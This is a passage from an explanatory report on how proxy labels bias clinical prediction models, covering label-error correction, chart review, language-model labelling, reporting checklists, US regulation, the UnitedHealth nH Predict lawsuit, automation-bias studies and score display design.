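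The team still has to read some charts from the 8,000, because those patients include the cases that nothing else in the record points to. It should also include patients with sparse records. Cross and colleagues warn that keeping only nearly complete records can remove large parts of some populations from a training set, and the same would happen to a chart sample.

### From the code to the true rate of disease

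Once a team knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the share of patients with the code to the share with the disease. Let *p* be the share coded, *π* the true share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The correction for label errors that Guerdan and colleagues use, with *α* = 1 − *Sp* and *β* = 1 − *Se*, then becomes

*π* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

If 6% of patients have the code, and the code has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%, the true share of patients with the outcome is (0.06 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.50 + 0.99 − 1), or 10.2%.

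| | Heart failure | No heart failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Not coded | 510 | 8,890 | 9,400 |
| Total | 1,020 | 8,980 | 10,000 |

About 85% of patients with the code have the disease, and the code correctly classifies 94% of all patients, but it misses half of all cases. A developer who saw only the first two figures would probably accept the label.

The result is sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity were 98% instead of 99%, the true share would be 8.3%. A team that borrows these figures from another hospital should try a range of values. If the calculated share is negative, the borrowed specificity is too low for the team's own records.

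Errors in the label also limit how well a good model can appear to perform. A model that identified heart failure perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.90 against this code, because 15% of coded patients don't have the disease and 5% of uncoded patients do. If a model scores 0.95 against the code, it has partly learned which patients get coded.

### When the code misses more cases in one group

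Suppose the 10,000 patients form two equal groups with the same rate of heart failure. The code has the same specificity in both groups, but it identifies 60% of cases in group A and 40% in group B.

| | True rate | Share coded | Coded patients who have the disease | Rate after correction with the overall sensitivity of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10.2% | 7.0% | 87% | 12.3% |
| Group B | 10.2% | 5.0% | 82% | 8.1% |

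Reading only coded charts would barely reveal the problem, since 87% and 82% are close. Correcting both groups with the overall sensitivity still leaves group A's apparent rate 50% higher than group B's, even though the true rates are equal.

The error also changes who gets help. Suppose the model's inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to, its predictions are perfectly calibrated to the code, and the nurse sees anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. A patient in group A reaches that threshold when the true probability of heart failure is 32%, compared with 49% for a patient in group B.

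Detecting such a difference requires reviewing many charts. In a random sample of 200 uncoded charts from each group, reviewers would expect to find about 9 missed cases in group A and 13 in group B, a gap that chance could easily produce. They would need nearly 2,000 uncoded charts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small audit that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

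### What disagreement between reviewers means

The example so far assumes that the reviewers are always right. To find out how reliable they are, researchers should have two clinicians read the same charts separately, without seeing the code, the model's score or each other's answers. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, recommends describing the qualifications and demographic characteristics of anyone who judged the outcome subjectively, and any steps taken to blind them.

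*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising prediction models, includes a question about whether researchers judged outcomes without using or knowing the predictors. Chart reviewers can't be fully blinded in this way because they can't avoid seeing the laboratory results that the model also uses. This is a reason to check the label against outside measures as well.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

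*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers read 200 charts. Both find heart failure in 30, both rule it out in 150, and they disagree on 20, with each reviewer finding it in 10 of those. They agree on 90% of the charts. Each finds heart failure in 20% of the charts, so they would agree on 68% by chance alone, and kappa is 0.69.

In a sample of mostly uncoded patients, the same reviewers might both find heart failure in one chart, both rule it out in 179 and again disagree on 20. They still agree on 90% of charts, but kappa is now 0.04 because chance could account for nearly all of that agreement. Neither figure is enough alone, so a team should publish the full counts.

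The rate at which two reviewers disagree can also be used to estimate how accurate a model could appear. If each reviewer is wrong about a fraction *e* of charts, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of them. If they disagree on 10% of charts, each is wrong about roughly 5%. A perfect model tested against one of these reviewers would seem about 95% accurate, and any model that did much better would be reproducing that reviewer's mistakes. Taking the majority answer of three such reviewers would cut the error rate to below 1%.

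That calculation is optimistic, because reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent. Cross and colleagues point out that labels from experts can reflect unconscious biases or substandard practice, and two doctors with the same training may share both. The reviewers also read the same chart, so if a fifth of people with heart failure have nothing in their charts to suggest it, both reviewers will agree that these patients do not have the condition. The code's true sensitivity would then be 40% rather than 50%, even if the kappa were high.

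It helps to ask reviewers why they disagreed. If they understood "heart failure" differently, the team has to redefine the target and start again. If the chart had too little information, another reviewer won't help, and the right label is "unknown".

### Outside measures and alternative labels

Outside measures can expose errors that the code and the chart share. In the cost study, blood tests and blood pressure readings showed differences in illness that the cost label missed. The invented hospital could invite a random sample of patients for a heart scan, or ask them how far they can walk before they get breathless. It would then compare groups A and B at the same model score. If people in group B are more breathless at every score, the label is probably missing illness in that group. The measure has to be independent of the label, so the hospital can't use BNP to check a label that includes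 BNP.

The hospital can then test whether a different label would change its decisions. It trains one model on the code and another on a broader label, which counts a patient as positive if they have either the code or a raised BNP with a diuretic prescription. Each model selects 500 patients for the nurse, and 380 patients appear on both lists. The choice of label affects only the 240 patients who appear on just one list, 120 from each, so reviewers read their charts.

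They find heart failure in 54 of the patients selected only by the model trained on the code, and in 84 of those selected only by the model trained on the broader label. Using the broader label thus identifies 30 more cases for the same amount of the nurse's time. The team didn't have to read the charts of the other 380 patients, who would see the nurse either way. The team should also count how many people from each group move on or off the list.

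### Labels made by language models

A language model can read every chart in a hospital, which makes it an attractive way to get the thousands of readings needed to compare groups. But its answers are still labels, and Alderman and colleagues include labels made by an algorithm among those that can carry bias, because the algorithm may already encode it. The hospital should therefore test the language model on charts that clinicians have read, excluding any charts used to write the model's instructions.

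Suppose that, measured against the reviewers, a language model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. These figures are invented too.

| | True cases found, out of 1,020 | People wrongly labelled as having heart failure | Share of positive labels that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code | 510 | 90 | 85% | 94% |
| Language model | 918 | 269 | 77% | 96% |

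The labels hardly differ in overall accuracy, but the language model finds nearly twice as many cases and wrongly labels three times as many people. The better label depends on the action that follows. Extra false positives matter little if the nurse only makes a phone call, but much more if patients start taking a drug.

Reviewers should sort the language model's errors by cause. A note can mention heart failure because the patient's father had it, because a doctor considered it and ruled it out, or because staff copied an old entry from visit to visit. Other notes describe swollen ankles and breathlessness but never name the disease. Departments write notes differently, so accuracy at one hospital does not reliably predict accuracy at another. The hospital has to repeat the test whenever it changes the language model or its instructions, since either change produces a new label.

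Clinicians' chart readings can also correct the overall rate. The language model labels 11.9% of all patients as having heart failure. In a random sample of 600 charts, it might label 71 as positive where clinicians find 61. The difference is 1.7% of the sample, and subtracting it gives a corrected rate of 10.2%. This works for the whole population, or for a group with enough charts in the sample, but it doesn't show which individual labels are wrong.

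Using the same notes for both the label and the model's inputs can also inflate the model's measured performance. If a doctor writes "known heart failure", a language model can turn that phrase into a positive label, and a prediction model that reads the same note can then predict the label almost perfectly. The AUROC will be very high, but the prediction model will only have identified a condition the doctor already knew about. Sepsis models that relied on clinicians' orders had a similar problem.

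Taking inputs only from notes written before the prediction time, and labels only from later notes, removes the most obvious overlap between them. But later notes can still contain text copied from earlier ones, and a patient whose doctors never suspected heart failure will still have a negative label. If the same language model produces the labels and summarises the notes for the prediction model, anything it misses will be missing from both the labels and the summaries, so testing against its labels can't reveal the error. The final test should use labels from outside the notes, such as the heart scans.

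### What published checklists ask about the outcome

Several groups have published guidance for people who build, report or appraise prediction models. *PROBAST+AI* has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* lists 27 main items that a paper should report. Alderman and colleagues wrote their 29 recommendations for STANDING Together, an international project.

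| Tool | What it covers about the label | What follows if the proxy is poor |
|---|---|---|
| *PROBAST+AI* (Moons and colleagues) | Whether researchers defined and assessed the outcome appropriately, in the same way for everyone, without knowledge of predictors and after a suitable interval | The appraiser can record a concern that the outcome doesn't match the intended use |
| *TRIPOD+AI statement* | How and when researchers assessed the outcome, why they chose it and whether the method was consistent across groups | Readers judge the reasons for themselves |
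| STANDING Together (Alderman and colleagues) | Who chose the labels, how they were produced and which are at high risk of bias | The publisher of the dataset highlights the risk |
| Bias checklist (Wang and colleagues) | Whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and whether it was measured similarly across groups | The appraiser rates the level of concern |
| Reviewer prompts (Adebamowo and colleagues) | Whether the proxy tracks the target in every population, and whether a negative label could mean that nobody tested the patient | Reviewers restrict the claim, ask for documentation or reject the use |

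A model that predicts cost could do well on the four outcome questions in *PROBAST+AI*, because insurers define cost clearly, record it for every claim without consulting the model's inputs, and date each payment. The mismatch between cost and need would appear only in the separate applicability rating, and only if the appraiser had recorded the intended use as finding patients in need rather than predicting cost.

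Wang and colleagues directly assessed the proxy used in four readmission models and judged it inadequate in all four. They considered readmission a measure of how much care people use, which depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek help, rather than of how much they need.

Adebamowo and colleagues go furthest with their ten prompts, because the last is to check whether a paper's strongest claim exceeds what its weakest link can support. They would use all ten only for higher-stakes claims, such as those about subgroups or clinical use, and the last one alone for everything else. They also argue that cost would have passed a conventional test of construct validity, which checks whether a measure captures what it is meant to. That seems to underrate the test, since anyone who applied it properly would have compared cost with illness in Black and White patients and found the gap.

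These tools rest largely on expert opinion. Moons and colleagues, for example, settled on their questions through three rounds of surveys and a meeting. That is a sensible way to agree on a list, but it doesn't show that using the list leads to better labels. Developers can also answer most of the questions without looking at any patient charts.

### What US software developers have to disclose

A hospital that buys a model can't audit the label unless it knows what the label was. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme that certifies health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so the certification rules considerably influence what developers disclose.

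ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the certification criterion for decision support. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, developers had to provide detailed "source attribute" information about predictive tools they supplied as part of certified software. ONC called this information the AI "model card".

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model card requirements entirely. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. ONC scaled back other parts of the proposal, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but it still removed the model card requirements. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward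 Course* (2026) explains that HTI-5 removes all the source attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027.

Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and, for some products, FDA rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. For most hospitals, the contract will be the practical way to get details about the label. It should require the vendor to state exactly what the model was trained to predict, how the label was built and from which records, and to give notice before changing any of this. It should also give the hospital the right to run the model on its own past patients and compare the scores with their charts. The hospital would need this comparison even if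 it had a complete model card, because a vendor can accurately describe a poor label.

### When to reject a label

Adebamowo and colleagues propose three responses, depending on the fault. Developers who claim more than the label supports should narrow the claim. If the problem is missing documentation, reviewers can approve the work on condition that the developers supply it. Reviewers should reject a clinical use if the label is already known to fail in the population concerned and no narrower claim would solve the problem. The burden of justification is on whoever wants to use the model.

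On this approach, the heart failure code is acceptable for some purposes but not others. A nurse could use it to invite patients who have the code to a clinic, since 85% of them would have the disease. A doctor shouldn't rule out heart failure because a model trained on the code gives a low score, and a health authority shouldn't use the code to compare disease rates in groups A and B.

If the programme exists to find people with undiagnosed heart failure, the hospital should reject the diagnosis code as a label. Those people have no code, so the model would be trained to treat them all as healthy. The hospital should also reject a label when its sensitivity clearly differs between groups, the team can't measure the difference well enough to correct it, and the score decides who gets help. It should also reject any label if neither the vendor nor the hospital can explain how its values were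 produced.

Rejecting a label has a drawback too, because the hospital then has to choose patients in some other way. If it goes back to relying on doctors' referrals, it may miss even more of the cases in group B than it would with the code. The team can check this in the charts it has already read by counting how many of the confirmed cases in each group doctors had referred.

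## What happens when a score stands in for clinical judgment

A label audit can show that a score predicts what its developers intended. A clinician using the score still has to decide what to do for one patient, and she usually needs facts that the score doesn't include. Suppose a model gives four ward patients the same 30% risk of deteriorating within a day.

| What the clinician finds | What would help | What the model's data include |
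|---|---|---|
| A blood clot in the lung | A drug that stops the clot growing | A fast pulse and low oxygen, but no scan yet |
| Too much morphine | An antidote | The dose, but not how drowsy he looks |
| Advanced cancer and a wish to die at home | Relief of breathlessness and a way home | The diagnosis, but not the wish |
| A loose oxygen sensor on a patient who is well | Refitting the sensor | A falsely low oxygen reading |

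Anyone who acted on the score alone would have to treat all four patients alike. The first two need different treatments because their risk has different causes. The third patient's predicted risk may be accurate, but little can lower it and she has other priorities. The fourth patient's predicted risk is wrong, as anyone who looked at his hand would see.

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two things a prediction can leave out. One is information, such as an electrocardiogram that the doctor has just seen but the model was not given. The other is what they call omitted payoffs, which are considerations that matter to the decision but aren't part of the predicted outcome, such as the third patient's wish to be at home.

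In principle, extra information can only help. Let *S* be the score, *Z* whatever else the clinician knows, and *u*(*a*) the value to the patient of action *a*. Then

E[max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*) | *S*, *Z*]] ≥ E[max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*) | *S*]].

Someone who uses *Z* perfectly does at least as well on average as someone who ignores it. This isn't guaranteed for clinicians who use *Z* badly, and the case for relying on scores rests largely on evidence that they often do.

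### How a number displaces the reasoning

A score's name can help it displace clinical judgment. Hospitals that used the cost-based algorithm received a "risk score", which a busy doctor could easily take to mean the patient's risk of getting sicker, and therefore their need for help. If the same number had been called "predicted spending next year", doctors would have been more likely to ask why spending should determine who gets a nurse.

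Staff can also come to treat a threshold as a rule. A hypothetical discharge nurse phones patients whose risk of readmission is at least one in three, partly because she has time for only ten calls a day. After a few months, her colleagues may assume that a patient at 32% doesn't need a call. But if the hospital hired a second nurse, the threshold would fall and that patient would get a call, although nothing about the patient had changed. Staff may follow the threshold even more rigidly if they have to justify in writing why they departed from it, but not why they followed it.

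The first number or diagnosis that someone sees can pull later judgments towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits by US veterans with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a clot in the lung. Doctors tested about 13% of patients for a clot overall, but were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test when the reason for the visit, written down before they saw the patient, mentioned heart failure. The study was observational, and some patients whose recorded reason mentioned heart failure may really have looked less likely to have a clot. A risk score at the top of a chart could have a similar effect, because doctors see it just as early and it looks more precise.

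Finally, managers can judge staff by the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the invented hospital pays a bonus for reducing readmissions. The nurse's phone calls might earn it, but the emergency department could also earn it by keeping returning patients overnight "under observation", which the database doesn't count as an admission. Recorded readmissions would then fall without any benefit to patients. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. Readmission may have been a tolerable proxy for unmet need before the bonus gave staff a reason to manipulate it.

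### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence suggests it is wrong. It can lead a clinician to act on a false alarm or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known experiment on biased models in hospital medicine. The software is now dated, but the design is still instructive. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw some cases without a model, some with a standard model's predictions, and some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model favoured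 pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had supposedly relied on.

| Model shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. The difference of 2.3 points between the two groups shown biased predictions could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that explanations let clinicians spot a bad model, as many people had hoped. The confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, is still compatible with a modest protective effect. By rough arithmetic from these vignette results, a model without explanations would help overall only if it misled clinicians like this in fewer than about one case in five. That estimate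 may not hold on a ward, where clinicians can examine the patient but have less time and more interruptions.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) later studied advice from a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six cases with the model's recommendations available. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. The trial was small and had no group without advice, so it measures the effect of bad advice only relative to good advice. Still, the result suggests that a training course may not be enough to stop doctors from following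 bad advice.

Good advice from a model can help clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. They went through the three conditions in that order, so part of the first gain might come from looking at each scan again. Another study in the review, of 118 non-experts, found that one type of explanation increased understanding, trust and satisfaction more than two others did, but more trust is an advantage only if the model is reliable.

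We learn rather little about bad proxies from experiments on how people make decisions with models. Guerdan and colleagues re-examined earlier experiments and found that only a small fraction studied anything related to target variable bias. Researchers usually introduce a different kind of fault. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, an analysis of a 2021 trial with 22 physicians, the software's list of ten possible diagnoses omitted the correct one in eight of 16 cases. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers shuffled the reasons given for a recommended insulin dose in ten cases, without telling the clinicians.

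A clinician can, in principle, notice that a list of diagnoses lacks heart failure or that the reasons given make no sense. When a model trained on cost accurately predicts cost rather than need, nothing on the screen looks wrong. Clinicians probably catch this problem less often than they catch a wrong diagnosis, but that is a guess. The closest real-world evidence comes from the care-management programme, where doctors corrected at most a small part of the cost score's bias.

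### Predicted length of stay in nursing facilities

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, a large American insurer, concerns several of these problems. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. Members who leave hospital sometimes need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility, and the plan decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth's plans use naviHealth, a contractor that a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, and naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a critical article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

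Predicting how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility is different from deciding whether Medicare covers the stay. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) explains that Medicare covers it if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only in such a facility. How long similar patients stayed is at best a proxy for when that need ends, since some of them may have left because a relative could take them in or because their insurer stopped paying.

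Even a perfect prediction of the average days of care that patients need would be a poor cut-off for coverage. Suppose ten patients look identical in the data but need 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 days of care. The average is 17 days, and a model that predicts 17 for all of them is as accurate as its inputs allow. If the insurer stops paying after 17 days, five patients lose a total of 25 days of care that they need.

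The error can also grow with each retraining. The records now show five patients who stayed 17 days instead of 18 to 26, so the average stay is 14.5 days. A model retrained on those records would predict 14.5, and if the insurer used that as the new cut-off, the next average would be 13.1. Each model would accurately predict the stays in its own training data. The court filings discussed here do not show that naviHealth retrained nH Predict this way.

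#### What each side claims

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint court filing, summarises both sides' positions. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict was the main factor in deciding how much care patients received, that it relied on superficial demographic information, and that the company forced its nurses and doctors to follow it. They say it replaced individual review of each patient's condition and of the recommendations of the patient's own doctors.

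UnitedHealth Group responds that physicians made all the disputed decisions. It calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan for future needs. According to its memorandum, care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve coverage but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

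Both accounts could be partly true. A physician might sign every denial while the prediction determines which cases reach the physician, and when. It therefore matters how the company managed its coordinators. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* relays a report by the news site STAT, based on internal documents, that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the goal risked discipline. If that is accurate, the company made the prediction a goal for its staff. In the example above, a coordinator could meet such a goal only by ignoring how much the ten patients differ.

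#### The 90% error rate

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the 90% error rate that press reports and social media posts often attribute to the tool is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare must face state law claims in class action suit*, a law firm's note, quotes the figure as an allegation from the complaint, along with the claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

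The reversal rate is a selective label because it covers only denials that patients appeal. Of 1,000 denials, patients would appeal two and win about 90% of those appeals, but the rate would leave out the other 998 denials. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while some of the sickest may be unable to. The appeal rate is also uncertain. The newsletter reports that across all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval and won more than 80% of those appeals, though the requests covered many kinds of care. High reversal rates are good evidence that insurers wrongly deny care to many of the people who appeal, but they don't measure how often nH Predict is wrong, since a reviewer can also misuse a reasonable prediction.

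The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites an October 2024 Senate investigation that reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using the contractor and the tool at the same time, it isn't possible to tell from the increase how much either one contributed.

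#### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed all the claims except those for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The company had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the remaining question is whether it kept that promise.

The March 2026 order requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its developers designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. It must also produce performance and pay records for the staff who recommend care. The company doesn't have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may learn only indirectly what the label was. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota expressly left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

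Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may change, because in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group again denied any liability and argued that a class action would be inappropriate. By then, no court had certified a class or found that nH Predict replaced anyone's judgment.

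### Rules on insurers' use of predictions

The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) addressed such tools in a 2023 rule that applied to coverage from January 2024, after Lokken's stay. Under the rule, Medicare Advantage plans must decide whether care is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

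In February 2024 guidance, CMS said that a plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but can't end payment for care after a hospital stay based on that prediction alone. The plan must first reassess the patient's condition. CMS did not object to cost control itself. UnitedHealth's memorandum quotes the 2023 rule's statement that tools for managing the use of care help reduce inappropriate care.

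California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar limits for the health plans and insurers that the state regulates. An algorithm that reviews requests for care must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and can't base its decision solely on group data. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The law generally wouldn't help someone in Lokken's position even in California, since federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Judge Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims for a related reason.

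Both sets of rules mainly govern who decides and what they must consider, and neither requires the insurer to justify its choice of label. A physician could read the whole chart, as the rules require, and still let a prediction of 17 days anchor her estimate of how long a patient needs care.

### Are clinicians any better without the score?

Psychologists have compared clinical judgment with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and formulas usually do at least as well. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, so the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper.

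Formulas can outperform clinicians partly because people are inconsistent. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg examined the judgments of 29 clinicians who used personality tests to decide whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments. The formulas used no information that the clinicians lacked, yet they generally diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same weights every time.

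Doctors also make mistakes that have nothing to do with software. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites retrospective studies in which cognitive biases contributed to about three-quarters of diagnostic errors. Reviewers who know how a case ended may see bias too readily, but few researchers doubt that the problem is large. Cross and colleagues warn that clinicians may also apply a model's advice unevenly, following it for some patients and overriding it for others.

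The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started the debate over formulas and clinical judgment, accepted that clinicians sometimes know something that justifies overriding a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, a clinician who sees that a patient's oxygen sensor is loose has reason to disregard a score based on its reading. But *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) argues that people who can override a formula find too many such exceptions, and so lose more accuracy than they gain.

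Those losses can include deaths. In the earlier invented example, a response team's visits to 100 flagged patients prevented 30 of 40 events. If the team dismisses 30 of the flags as false alarms, skips those visits, and chooses no better than chance, 12 of the skipped patients will deteriorate, and visits would have prevented nine of those events. The cases of high-risk patients whom emergency doctors did not test for heart attacks support the same conclusion, although those doctors had no score to override.

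This evidence refutes the idea that clinicians should simply trust their own judgment over a score. It is much weaker support for a score trained on a poor proxy, because comparisons of people with formulas normally judge both against a recorded outcome. In the first table of eight invented patients, a nurse who phoned B, E and F would have reached everyone who was going without help. Judged against readmission, she would have been right about only one of those three, while the model caught all three readmissions. A researcher with only the hospital's database would therefore have advised her to follow the model.

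Clinicians' disagreement with a score may reflect only inconsistency or bias, so it doesn't show that they are pursuing the true target. To find out whether overrides help, a hospital has to follow up the patients whose scores its staff overrode and judge their outcomes by a measure closer to the true target than the label used to train the model.

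## Designing outputs and workflows that keep the score one input

A team with a trained model still has to decide what appears on the screen, when it appears, who sees it and what that person should do next. These choices affect how easily clinicians can use what they know about a patient that isn't in the model's inputs. The evidence on these choices is limited. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of work published from 2010 to May 2025, found studies too varied to pool, and much of the evidence discussed below comes from single hospitals or small groups of clinicians.

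### Naming the label

The cheapest design choice is to put the label's name on the screen.

| Label used in training | Name that hides it | Name that states it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care in the next year | Risk score | Predicted spending next year |
| Readmission in this hospital's database | Readmission risk | Chance of readmission here within 30 days, with usual follow-up |
| Transfer to intensive care | Deterioration index | Chance of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours |

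Naming the predicted outcome precisely lets clinicians judge whether the prediction is relevant to their decision. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud while they planned treatment for four real sepsis cases. Each doctor had a different display for each of three cases and no model for the fourth. Some displays showed a prediction of death during the hospital stay, and others showed a prediction of whether the patient would be on vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) after 12 hours, as a proxy for severity. One doctor thought death was the right outcome, because nothing else matters if the patient doesn't live. Another rarely thought about these patients in terms of mortality and wanted to know how to get them off vasopressors. The study didn't test a vaguer name, but if the number had been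 called "risk", neither doctor could have judged whether it predicted the outcome they cared about.

### One score or several

Each of the three ward patients in the earlier example ranked highest for a different outcome, so a combined score would have hidden why each needed attention. Separate predictions keep that information. MedPath's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* describes a trial sponsored by the University of Maryland, Baltimore, that gives staff two scores, one for the risk of sepsis within four hours and one for the risk of deterioration. The deterioration score still combines cardiac arrest and death with two staff decisions (unplanned transfer to intensive care and a call to the rapid response team).

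More scores can also mean more false alarms. If two scores each wrongly flag 5% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent, 9.75% of those patients get at least one false flag. A reasonable compromise is to send alerts for only one outcome and show the other predictions to anyone who opens the record.

### Showing uncertainty and missing data

A patient who has just arrived may have no laboratory results. Many models fill in missing results with typical values and show a score that looks as certain as any other. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents SepsisLab, a prototype that shows what data are missing and suggests how to fill the gaps. It plots the patient's sepsis risk so far and its likely course over the next few hours, with a shaded band for uncertainty.

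To calculate the band, the software fills in the missing results many times with plausible values and measures how much the predictions vary. Call that variation *U*. For each missing test *i*, it then simulates possible results and calculates the average variation that would remain, *Uᵢ*. The most informative test is the one with the largest

expected reduction in uncertainty = *U* − *Uᵢ*.

The clinician sees the five most informative tests and can select one to preview how its result might change the forecast. On past intensive care data, the model's AUROC was 0.79 without any laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results the method selected, and 0.90 with all of them.

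Five doctors and a nurse tried the prototype on ten past cases in sessions of about half an hour. All six liked the test recommendations, although they had all ended up ignoring the sepsis alert in their own hospital's software. But their own complaints had shaped the design, and the study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether their decisions improved. It shows that clinicians might welcome help with gathering evidence, but not that such help leads to better diagnoses.

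The band around a score measures uncertainty about the label, so a cost model with complete billing data could have a very narrow band and still be badly wrong about need. The test that would most reduce the model's uncertainty may not change treatment, so a clinician should ask what she would do differently after each possible result.

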